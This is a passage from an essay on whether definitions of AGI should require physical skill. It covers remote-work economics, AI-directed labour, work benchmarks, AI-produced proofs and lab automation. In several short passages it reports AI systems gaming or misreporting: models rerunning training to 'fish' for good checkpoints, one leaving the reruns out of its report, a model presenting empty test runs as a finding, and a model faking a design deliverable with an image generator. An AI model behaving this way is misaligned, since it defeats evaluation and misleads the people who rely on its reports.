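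The typing hand is more impressive because it was real. Claude Fable 5.1 spent two and a half hours learning to type random digits on a number pad with the hand, which has 22 joints. The resulting controller then typed the first 100 digits of pi three times, at about five keys a second, with one mistake in total. Fable could not have chosen the movements itself nearly that fast.

This answers the claim that a slow model can't bring about fast movement. But a number pad stays still and its keys all respond the same way, so the result is weak evidence about catching a falling glass. Catching one would also require the controller to perceive something new quickly and without help.

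### From a demonstration to a product

One objection to the premise about bodies, and above all to the word "soon", is that a robot shown working in a video may still be years from working in a kitchen. Understanding AI quotes Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2024 that he had rarely seen a technology go from laboratory demonstration to deployed robot in less than ten years. Self-driving cars are the best-known example. In 2015, the head of Google's project said his team was determined that his 11-year-old son would never need a driving licence. The project, now called Waymo, runs taxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car.

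Some of the delay comes from faults that have nothing to do with intelligence. After long use, a few of Agility Robotics' humanoids began to fall over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had slowly bent, so crouching unplugged a cable and standing up plugged it back in. Understanding AI argues that faster progress in AI wouldn't necessarily help with such problems.

Binder replies that Waymo expands slowly because it has to map each new city and build software for it, which a system with human-level intelligence wouldn't need to do. He also argues that a few years of delay matter little when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This second argument is reasonable if the question is whether robots will eventually transform industry, but the length of the delay is central to deciding whether a cognitive-only definition leaves out much for long.

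How much AI could shorten robot testing depends on the type of fault. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. It needs about 30,000 consecutive successful attempts. At four minutes each, these would take one robot 83 days of non-stop work, or 100 robots 20 hours. Adding robots therefore greatly speeds up the search for rare mistakes. It helps much less when a part bends a little at every step and eventually loosens a cable, because each robot still has to take thousands of steps before the cable comes loose. An AI engineer might spot the weakness in the original design. If it doesn't, it has to wait for a robot to wear out, though it might then find the cause in minutes.

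## How far AI without a body could change the economy

AI that could do all remote work might transform the economy even if skilled robots were still twenty years away. If so, a definition of AGI that leaves out physical tasks would not set a trivially low bar, and governments, employers and workers would still need to prepare for AI that meets it.

This defence depends on two claims: that remote work makes up a large share of the economy, and that automating it would greatly raise output while people still did everything else. The second claim is harder to support, because a house that takes a minute to design still takes months to build. Both claims matter mainly to people who want "AGI" to refer to something with large consequences.

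### How much work is remote

During the lockdowns of 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman made the best-known estimate of how many US jobs people could do entirely from home. They classified nearly 1,000 occupations using O*NET, a database of what workers do, sponsored by the US Department of Labor. They inferred whether each job could be done at home from survey answers about other things, such as whether workers used email less than once a month, dealt with violent people every week or worked outdoors every day. They concluded that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home and that these jobs paid about 46% of all wages, which means they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs.

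In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Matthew Barnett counted tasks instead of jobs and estimated that 34% of them could be done remotely. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o label every task in the O*NET database of occupations as remote or not, and checked a small random sample by hand.

The share of work that can be done remotely depends on whether one counts jobs or tasks, because most jobs mix remote and in-person tasks. Suppose an economy has one accountant, one teacher and one roofer, each with ten tasks. The accountant can do all ten remotely, the teacher can do four, including marking and planning lessons, and the roofer can do none. Then 14 of the 30 tasks (47%) can be done remotely, but only one of the three jobs can be done entirely remotely. If a lockdown forces the teacher to give lessons by video, two of the three jobs can be done from home, although the tasks in each job are the same.

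Something like this probably explains why the two estimates look so similar. In Barnett's data, only 13% of occupations have five most important tasks that can all be done remotely, far below Dingel and Neiman's 37%. He suggests the pandemic lowered people's standards for what counted as doing a job adequately from home. A doctor who sees patients by video is working remotely, but may not be giving the same care.

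Counting tasks suits the study of AI better, since companies usually automate jobs piece by piece. But a share of tasks isn't a share of the economy, because a task that fills every morning can count the same as one that comes up twice a year. The 46% share of wages is arguably the better starting point for estimating effects on output, even though it rests on the looser pandemic standard.

Other measures give remote work a larger share. Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, divide the economy into a physical sector and an "intelligence" sector, which covers whatever people can do virtually. They note that 34% of US workers don't use a keyboard, and that manual occupations account for 30% of earnings and 44% of employment. This would leave between 56% and 70% for the intelligence sector. But they also class surgery and classroom teaching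 as physical because the worker has to be there, and many surgeons and teachers use keyboards, so the keyboard figure understates the physical sector as they define it.

The choice between these figures affects whether a system with no physical skill could meet the definition in OpenAI's Charter, if that definition covers physical work too. Such a system, even if it did every remote job perfectly, would fall just short if those jobs earn 46% of all wages, but could qualify if they earn 56% or more.

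### The bottleneck

Suppose a building firm gets a hundred times as much architecture, accounting and planning, but no more bricklayers. It will probably waste fewer bricks and choose better projects, but it won't build a hundred times as many houses. If the whole economy works like this firm, physical work will limit output however good AI becomes at everything else.

Economists describe such limits with a production function, which gives the output that a combination of inputs can produce. Barnett uses a common one:

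Y = A × [α × R^ρ + (1 − α) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- Y is total output.
- R is the amount of remote labour, whether people or AI systems supply it.
- N is the amount of all other labour, most of it physical.
- α is the weight of remote labour. If R and N both start at 1, it equals remote labour's initial share of income.
- A is a multiplier for the general level of technology.
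- ρ says how easily remote and other labour can replace each other.

Economists usually express ρ as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When σ is below 1, the two kinds of labour are hard to substitute for each other, and the scarce one limits output. When σ is above 1, a firm with plenty of one can largely manage without the other. When σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the production formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = A × R^α × N^(1−α).

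Suppose A, R and N all start at 1, so output is 1, and α is one-third. AI then raises R to 100 while N stays the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and 100 to the power of −1 is 0.01. The bracket comes to 0.0033 + 0.6667 = 0.67, and output is 1/0.67, or about 1.5. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5, and the square root of 100 is 10. The bracket comes to 3.33 + 0.67 = 4, and output is 4 squared, or 16.

The table extends the example to other elasticities and to the 46% share. The last column shows the share of total income that goes to remote labour after the increase, assuming each kind of labour earns what an extra unit of it adds to output.

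| Elasticity (σ) | Output if α is one-third | Output if α is 46% | Remote labour's later share of income, if α is one-third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 0.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 times | 2.4 times | 2% |
| 1 | 4.6 times | 8.3 times | 33% |
| 2 | 16 times | 26 times | 83% |
| 4 | 25 times | 37 times | 94% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an infinite amount of remote labour could not multiply output by more than 1/(1 − α), which is 1.5 when the share α is one-third. A hundredfold increase brings output close to that limit, so a further hundredfold increase would add very little. At an elasticity of 2, output would keep rising without limit as remote labour increased.

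Barnett gives a historical example of each pattern. Farming once made up most of the economy in many countries. Machines made it far more productive, but people wanted only so much food, and agriculture is now 1% to 2% of US output. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, by contrast, powered looms made cloth cheap, and the textile industry grew into a major part of the economy. Nobody knows yet whether remote work will shrink as a share of the economy, as farming did, or grow, as textiles did.

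A 50% increase in total output would be a very large change, so the cognitive-only bar still matters despite the bottleneck objection. But the bottleneck would prevent explosive growth, at least until robots or something else can expand the supply of physical work.

### What the elasticity might be

Nobody has measured the elasticity between remote and other work directly, so economists have had to infer it from other things.

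Barnett relies most on evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers switched to working from home in 2020, yet US output fell by only about 9% between the last quarter of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, and part of that fall came from people who stopped working altogether. He reasons that output should have fallen much more if remote work were a poor substitute for work in person. Fitting his production function to US data gave an elasticity of substitution of 12.9, though he warns readers not to trust the exact number.

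The shift to remote work while workplaces were closed is weak evidence for such a high value. An accountant working from home still did the same kind of work, and firms did not replace bricklayers with software. The tasks that moved home were also the ones best suited to it, so their success shows little about the tasks that didn't move. Government payments also kept up people's spending during the closures.

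Barnett concedes that many of these tasks may have been remote all along, with people going to the office for a small gain in productivity. He argues that remote work would then be a larger share of the economy, so automating it would still have a huge effect. This is fair, but a larger share would raise the limit on output without removing it. If remote work were 60% of the economy and the elasticity were 0.5, output could grow to at most 2.5 times its current level.

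His other evidence is a review of 682 estimates, from 72 studies, of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most fell between 1 and 3. After allowing for a tendency to publish lower estimates, the reviewers put the true value closer to 4. But skilled work isn't the same as remote work. A surgeon is highly skilled and has to be in the room, while a call-centre worker may need little training and can work from anywhere. When a hospital replaces two junior nurses with one senior nurse, it replaces less skilled workers with a more skilled one, but all of them do physical work, so the change isn't evidence that remote work can replace physical work.

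Barnett uses 0.5 as a pessimistic figure, a value studies often assume for substitution between food and all other goods. People need food to live, so he doubts that physical work could be harder to replace than food. Kording and Marinescu use 0.6, the middle of the range for capital and labour in US manufacturing. They treat machines as roughly physical and workers as roughly intellectual, which is a loose fit because many factory workers do manual work.

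All these figures also come from fairly small changes, and the production function assumes that the elasticity stays the same however far R rises. The elasticity may well fall, because firms would presumably start with the easiest replacements, such as a video call instead of a site visit, and then run out of them. Other physical things, such as a roof, can't be replaced this way. An economy could therefore look flexible in today's data and hit a bottleneck later.

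Barnett projects what would happen if AI increased remote labour by a factor of 100 to 1,000, which would take tens of billions of digital workers. He estimates that ten billion of them would need about 250 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and thinks the world could have that much computing power in the early 2030s. He assumes that remote work starts at 34% of all work and that about half of remote workers find other jobs after AI displaces them.

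At an elasticity of 0.5, US output roughly doubles. The worked example gave only 1.5 times because it ignored displaced workers moving into other work. If half of the 34% do so, the amount of that work rises by about a quarter, and output rises to 1.5 × 1.26, or about 1.9 times its original level. Even in the pessimistic case, a good part of the gain comes from former office workers moving into other work.

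At an elasticity of 10, output rises more than tenfold. Barnett considers this more likely than a doubling, and he doesn't rule out a hundredfold rise. Spread over a decade, a doubling would mean growth of about 7% a year, and a tenfold rise more than 25%. He adds that his method leaves out new inventions, which could push growth higher. On cautious assumptions, a doubling seems a reasonable estimate of the effect of fully automating remote work, provided the displaced workers find other jobs. The tenfold figure needs an elasticity well above 1, and evidence from the pandemic doesn't show that it is that high.

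### Wages in a two-sector economy

Economic output could double while most people became poorer. Kording, an AI researcher, and Marinescu, an economist, built their model partly to find out what would happen to wages.

They start from the effector, which is anything that changes the physical world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence makes effectors less wasteful. They call the point at which every effector is working at its limit, and more intelligence adds nothing, "intelligence saturation". A better recipe improves a meal, for example, but someone still has to cook it. In their model, each sector has its own equipment, and workers move freely between the two. AI takes over a growing share of tasks in the intelligence sector, and the people who did them move to the physical sector.

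Automation pushes wages up by raising output, which makes workers more valuable, but it also pushes them down by crowding workers into physical jobs, where each extra worker adds less than the one before. Under Kording and Marinescu's baseline values, the wage is proportional to (Y/β)^(1/σ), where Y is output, β is the share of all workers in the physical sector and σ is 0.6.

Suppose a wave of automation raises output by 10% and the physical sector's share of workers from 30% to 31.5%, a 5% increase. Wages rise by about 8% because output has grown faster than the share. If a later wave raises output by only 4% and the share from 30% to 33%, a 10% increase, wages fall by about 9%.

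In their baseline simulation, wages rise and then fall as automation spreads. They call this a cautionary tale because early pay rises might persuade governments that workers have nothing to fear. The result depends on a fixed amount of AI capital. If AI capital doubles every six months, wages rise throughout and then level off, because the growth in output outweighs the crowding. Once wages level off, Marinescu told Penn Today, "there is nothing more to be gained" from adding AI.

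While automation is spreading, a higher elasticity hurts wages, because customers can switch from physical goods and services to virtual ones just as displaced workers are arriving in the physical sector. But once AI does all the intelligence tasks, a higher elasticity helps wages, because they can keep growing with output instead of hitting a ceiling. Kording doubts that the elasticity is high. He told Penn Today that "we kind of need actual stuff" as long as people live in the physical world.

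The model leaves out much of the difficulty of changing jobs. A 58-year-old accountant would need time to retrain as a scaffolder, and may never become a good one. Kording and Marinescu also chose several of the values in their simulations only as illustrations, so the results are a better guide to whether wages might rise or fall than to how much they might change.

Their evidence that intelligence saturates is suggestive at best. They note that computers and the internet added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at their peak, and that Danish workers who used AI chatbots saved only about 3% of their time. But none of these technologies could do a whole job, so we can learn little from them about what would happen if a firm could hire a thousand tireless AI engineers for the price of one human.

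The model also assumes that people remain the main source of physical labour. If AI researchers soon produced good robots, as Binder expects, the plateau would be brief. What happened next would depend on how fast robots could build more robots.

### AI instructions, human hands

AI might also ease the bottleneck before robots arrive by telling people what to do. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls this AI-directed human labour. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. AI would watch them, advise each of them as they worked, find ways to speed up whole factories, and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects.

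For example, a plumber's apprentice could point a camera under a basin, and an AI could tell them which joint to loosen first. The AI would diagnose the problem and plan the repair, while the apprentice did the manual work. This needs no progress in robotics, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come before fully automated factories.

They estimate that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

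| Source of the gain | Increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | People leave cognitive jobs that AI has taken over |

The product is 12, which they round to 10. They call the work a rough research note and give no date for the tenfold rise. They think the change could in principle happen quite quickly, depending on regulation and how well people adapt.

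The estimate for extra workers looks too high for the United States. Dingel and Neiman estimate that 63% of jobs can't be done from home. Even if all other workers moved into these jobs, the number of people doing them would rise by a factor of only 1.6. If half of displaced remote workers found other work, as Barnett assumes, the factor would be about 1.3. Manual occupations alone employ 44% of workers, so their workforce could double, but only if nearly every office worker switched. The new workers would also need tools, vehicles and somewhere to work, and without enough of these, output would grow more slowly than the workforce.

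The other two gains probably overlap. Some firms are more productive because they employ better workers, so multiplying the two figures counts that advantage twice. Top firms may also have newer machines, better sites or stronger brands, which an AI can't pass on by giving instructions. A tenfold rise in physical output would also take far more steel, timber and electricity, even with much less waste.

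Good instructions can give a worker knowledge, but not what Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity, such as steady hands. A voice in an earpiece can tell a new welder which setting to use and when to stop, but the welder still needs months of practice to lay down an even seam. The method should therefore work best where people lose time because they don't know what to do, as in repairing an unfamiliar machine, and worst where they know what to do but lack the skill or strength. Many workers would also object to having a camera record every movement, and some would refuse.

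With more cautious figures of 1.5 for better workers, 1.5 for better firms and 1.26 for extra hands, the gain is about 2.8 times. These figures are only illustrative, but the tenfold estimate depends heavily on taking the high end of each range. A 2.8-fold gain would still be enormous. If the elasticity is 0.5 and remote labour is already abundant, output rises in proportion to physical labour, so making that labour twice as effective doubles the ceiling on output.

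Forethought agrees with Kording and Marinescu that better instructions stop helping at some point, because human bodies can work only so fast, but they disagree about how far away that point is. Researchers could gather some evidence by assigning some crews of builders or mechanics to work with AI guidance and others without, then comparing how many jobs they finish over several months.

### How much remote work AI does now

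All these projections concern AI that can do every remote task, or nearly every one. Current systems can't, although they are improving quickly.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. An agent gets the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Scale Labs, which runs the evaluations, has three people compare each result with what a paid professional produced. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which a majority judge the AI's work at least as good. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika 2025) reported a top rate of 2.5% in October 2025.

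By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the improvement came from changes to the test setup. The testers had added a second AI agent that criticised each piece of work before delivery, and they allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models.

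One project required a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had used an image generator, and the three-dimensional model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An AI judge would probably miss this, because it would have to open the model in the right software to notice. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate found by human judges.

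How long a project would take a person had little effect on whether AI models could complete it. They finished in minutes some coding and digital art projects that would have taken a person hours, but failed at work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music by ear. Lacking a body does not explain such failures. A system that failed five projects in six would fall well short of the drop-in remote worker, even if the job involved no physical work.

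Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave newer models a harder test of office work in *We tried to automate Epoch*, using tasks from their own work at Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research. The test covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee. They still failed, because a manager would have sent back every piece of work.

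In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported the empty runs as a discovery about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that the latest models didn't meet the standard for employees either.

Hong and colleagues dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. They expect automation to spread this way. A model that does 90% of a task well saves some time, but someone has to find and fix the rest. People hand the task over once the model is reliable enough to leave alone.

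Even a perfect score on tests such as the Remote Labor Index would not mean that AI could do all remote work. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in these tests are well defined and mostly self-contained. A freelance designer gets a brief, but an employee often has to work out what the brief should be, remember what the client disliked last year and persuade colleagues to agree.

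Clients haven't simply replaced freelancers with AI. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, found that demand was shifting between kinds of work, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. OpenAI has an interest in this finding, and the pattern could change once models can finish more projects alone.

The tasks that AI can't yet do create a bottleneck within remote work itself. Suppose AI took over nine-tenths of the hours in every remote job, and people still had to do the remaining tenth. The same number of people could then produce at most ten times as much remote work, not a hundred times. With a remote share of one-third and an elasticity of 0.5, this limit would hardly matter. Total output would grow to 1.4 times its original level, compared with 1.5 times if remote work grew a hundredfold. With an elasticity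 of 2, output would grow to 3 times its original level instead of 16. The largest projections therefore depend on both a high elasticity and AI taking over the last and most awkward parts of office work, which current tests mostly leave out.

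## How far AI without a body could change research

Scientists and mathematicians do much of their work at a desk, and a single result can change what thousands of other people do. A system without a body could finish more of this work alone in fields that rely less on new observations of the physical world.

| Kind of research | New observation needed | What a system without a body can finish alone | What still takes hands |
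|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and theory | None | Proofs and the checking of proofs | Keeping the computers running |
| Software and AI research | Tests of programs, which computers run themselves | Whole projects, given enough computing power | Building and repairing chips and data centres |
| Analysis of existing data | None, until the data run out | Finding patterns and checking them against other data | Collecting data and testing new explanations |
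| Laboratory or field experiment | A great deal | Design and analysis | Preparing samples, running experiments and fixing equipment |

The third column shows what an AI could do without a body, which in most fields is more than current models can do. Some sciences don't fit the division well. Astronomers, for example, constantly need new observations, but they can get them by sending instructions to a telescope. An AI could do the same as long as somebody maintains the telescope.

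### Mathematics

In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, waves can concentrate intensely in one place only briefly, so at a typical moment they are much less concentrated than in the worst case. The proof covers every dimension and settles two other well-known problems that follow from the conjecture. One is the Kakeya conjecture, about shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Human mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025.

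According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), the key to the proof was a newly constructed partial differential equation. OpenAI had the proof on October 18 and a day later had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The company then asked outside experts how to release the result, and published both versions.

A Lean proof either passes an automated check or fails it, so nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) explained when OpenAI released an earlier batch of proofs, but both tasks can be done at a desk.

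Mathematics can be done without a body because it builds on definitions and earlier theorems, which people have already written down, and because no measurement could overturn a valid proof. A model can also try an argument, find the gap and try again without waiting for samples to grow or cool, or for supplies to arrive.

This makes it possible to produce proofs in bulk. On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given its model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the 372 results. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the other proofs and repaired 14. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

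A proof can be finished before anyone understands it. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the October manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, the computer scientist Henry Yuen complains that the central idea of one of the company's papers is buried deep in the text, and that he gains no understanding from the Lean proof either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, but has no doubt that some would lead to useful things if mathematicians absorbed the ideas behind them. He adds that people could leave the understanding and applying to AI as well. That work wouldn't require a body either, at least until someone wanted to build something.

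Theories about nature are different, because a proof can only establish what follows from a theory. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, the work of 10,000 agents, showed that the equations of fluid flow can "blow up". The equations treat water as perfectly smooth, whereas real water consists of molecules, so the proof doesn't show that water in a pipe ever does this. Someone who wanted to know how water behaves under the most extreme conditions would have to measure it.

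### AI research

Experiments in AI research are programs. A researcher with an idea for training a model writes code, starts a training run and looks at the score, and an AI can do all of this through a computer.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this share as one of three things the public should be able to track, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

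An experiment published the following month looks much less impressive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor (GPU) time and no internet access. The benchmark was a recent method, devised by human researchers, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

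Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous reading, but its method also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for the slowdown. Fable 5's technique did not help. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one happened to score well, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's report did not mention the repeats, so anyone relying on these models would have had to check everything they wrote.

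The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, probably included the human method, but the models still didn't fully match its results. So the method was hard to carry out as well as to think of, even though it required only a computer.

The two findings are compatible. Anthropic estimated a share of all its research and development, much of which consists of writing code, running tests and finding faults. Epoch AI tested whether a model could make one particular kind of discovery from start to finish. A model could lead a quarter of a laboratory's work without producing an original idea. Neither result shows how close AI is to replacing researchers, because Anthropic used its own models to grade their contribution and Epoch AI tried only one problem.

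AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports this reading with two more cases. In each, agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's human authors graded their work. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the authors rejected their answers both times.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI is speeding up a whole laboratory by spending 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one depending on how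 one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Even a doubling achieved partly by human researchers is a large effect for AI systems without bodies. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the doubling, so Anthropic seems to be getting more progress from the same amount of computing power.

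AI without a body would still need chips. The Decoder describes an Anthropic scenario in which AI systems improve themselves without human help and only computing power limits the pace. In that scenario, the physical work happens earlier. Nobody has to touch anything during a training run, but people have to make the processors, wire up the data centre, supply it with power and replace the parts that fail.

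AI research depends on chips less strictly than biology depends on mice, because adding chips can shorten an experiment. Epoch AI's 3,000 GPU-hours would take about 16 days on eight GPUs and, if the work divided perfectly, three hours on 1,000. An AI that owned enough chips could speed up its experiments, including simulated ones aimed at better robots, and could continue for years with the data centres that already exist. If it needed ten times as many data centres, it would have to wait for builders and electricians.

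### Data that already exist

Scientists have collected far more data than they have had time to study. In one recent project, thousands of agents running on GPT-Rosalind, an OpenAI model, took 32 minutes to analyse existing data from millions of mouse brain cells on the effects of disrupting particular genes. The agents compared these effects with the scientific literature and suggested biological mechanisms that might explain them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). OpenAI did the work with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, a biomedical institute.

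The result was a list of mechanisms "for scientists to test". A system without a body can finish a project like this alone if the answer is already in the data, such as whether a pattern seen in one set of cells also appears in another. If two explanations fit everything that anyone has measured, somebody has to disrupt another gene and observe the effect before the project can be finished.

Faster analysis also moves the delay to laboratory testing. If a laboratory can test 20 mechanisms a year, it would need a century to test 2,000. The agents would help most by identifying which 20 to test first. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier*, a study of more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 68% had used it to develop research ideas, and 98% of those surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. People who already use a product are likely to be optimistic about it, and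 these figures don't show how many of the ideas held up when tested.

### How fast the physical world allows

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei applies the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence, asking how much more of it helps when other things are scarce. He lists several limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and experiments often have to happen in sequence because each depends on the last. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist. He doubts, for example, that more intelligence would help particle physicists much without a bigger accelerator. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits slow down work such as clinical trials, and nobody can break the laws of physics.

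The time that physical processes take can sharply limit how much AI speeds up research. Suppose a study takes a year, with three months of planning and analysis and nine months of waiting for mice to age. An AI that did all the desk work instantly would cut the study to nine months, making it only a third faster. Running ten such studies at once would help if they were independent, but not if each needed the result of the one before.

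Amodei expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. At ten times the usual speed, a year-long study would have to take about five weeks, so faster thinking alone would not be enough. The AI would have to avoid most of the waiting, for example by using cells instead of mice, measuring an early sign of ageing, or choosing an experiment that makes three others unnecessary. Amodei argues that AI will find more of these shortcuts over time, although the limits on speed will never disappear entirely.

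His best evidence is that a few discoveries have driven much of modern biology and that some of them could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years or so to realise that they could use it to edit genes. The slow pace of experiments on mice does not explain that delay. However, missed opportunities are easy to pick out afterwards. For every CRISPR there may be thousands of equally promising ideas that fail in the lab, and an AI would have to predict which ones would work or pay to test them.

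### A laboratory run by a language model

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory, where robots move liquids between plates of tiny wells. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the contents of broken-up cells instead of living ones. The cost depends on the proportions of many ingredients, and there are far too many combinations to try them all.

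GPT-5 proposed a batch of recipes, and software checked that the robots could carry them out. The robots mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each well had produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The best recipe produced protein at $422 per gram, about 40% less than the previous record of $698.

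People still prepared the ingredients, loaded them into the machines and improved the laboratory's procedures. The task also suited automation unusually well, because the reactions take only hours, the steps are nearly all liquid handling, and the protein glows green, so a light sensor can measure it. A study of ageing mice would have none of these advantages. OpenAI and Ginkgo tested only this protein, and the recipe may work less well for others.

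In an older case, the physical work was apparently less of a problem than the analysis. In 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley called the A-Lab mixed and baked powders for 17 days, and its developers reported that it had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted. Other chemists argued the next year that it had made none. Their main complaint was that the software had misread the X-ray patterns that show what a powder contains. The robot had apparently handled the powders well enough, and the dispute was over analysis that a good chemist does at a screen.

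### The principal investigator

GPT-5 handled no lab equipment, but its instructions led to the creation of 36,000 mixtures. Some people would call this physical competence exercised through a computer. In his essay, Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run, as a principal investigator (the head of a research group) does with graduate students.

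Suppose a principal investigator hasn't used a pipette for twenty years. She chooses the questions, designs the experiments and notices when a result looks wrong. When the work succeeds, her colleagues rightly credit her with the discovery, but they wouldn't hire her as a technician because of it. Directing skilled technicians well doesn't make her good at pipetting, just as paying a plumber doesn't make someone competent at plumbing.

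An AI that orders experiments is like a scientist who has technicians carry them out. It deserves credit for the science, and who does the pipetting may hardly matter for predicting how fast research will go. But the physical competence belongs to the technicians, or to the software that turns "add five microlitres" into a robot's movements. It would belong to the AI only if the AI steered the robot itself, whereas GPT-5 only chose the recipes.

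Comparing an AI without a body to a principal investigator overstates the AI's abilities in one respect, because most principal investigators spent years doing bench work before they stopped. They know which steps tend to go wrong and what a spoiled sample looks like. One could test how much a group's success depends on such skills by replacing its technicians with novices who follow the written instructions exactly. If the experiments stopped working, that would show that the instructions had left something out.

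In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None of the scientists he spoke to had managed it from published descriptions alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built one, though this contact did not guarantee a working laser.

Scientists call what was missing tacit knowledge. Some of it consists of facts that nobody thought to write down, such as how short a particular wire has to be, and an AI could learn these by asking enough questions. Some of it is perception, such as seeing that a dish of cells looks unhealthy before any measurement shows it, and a model with a good camera and enough examples might learn that too. The rest is the steadiness and timing that Stanley and Krakauer call motor acuity. Collins's study can't show how much each of these contributed, and it covers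 only one type of apparatus.

Automated laboratories make some manual skill unnecessary, since a machine dispenses the same volume every time. They also limit an AI to experiments that the machines can already do. For example, recording the activity of a single neuron in a living mouse involves easing a glass tube with a microscopic tip up to the cell, and an AI would probably need a person who had spent months learning how to do it.

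## How leaving out robotics changes forecasts

Adding a physical requirement to a definition of AGI can delay its forecast arrival but can't bring it forward, because any system that meets the definition with the requirement also meets the one without it. The length of the delay depends on how closely progress in robotics follows progress in the other abilities the definition requires.

### The arithmetic of one more requirement

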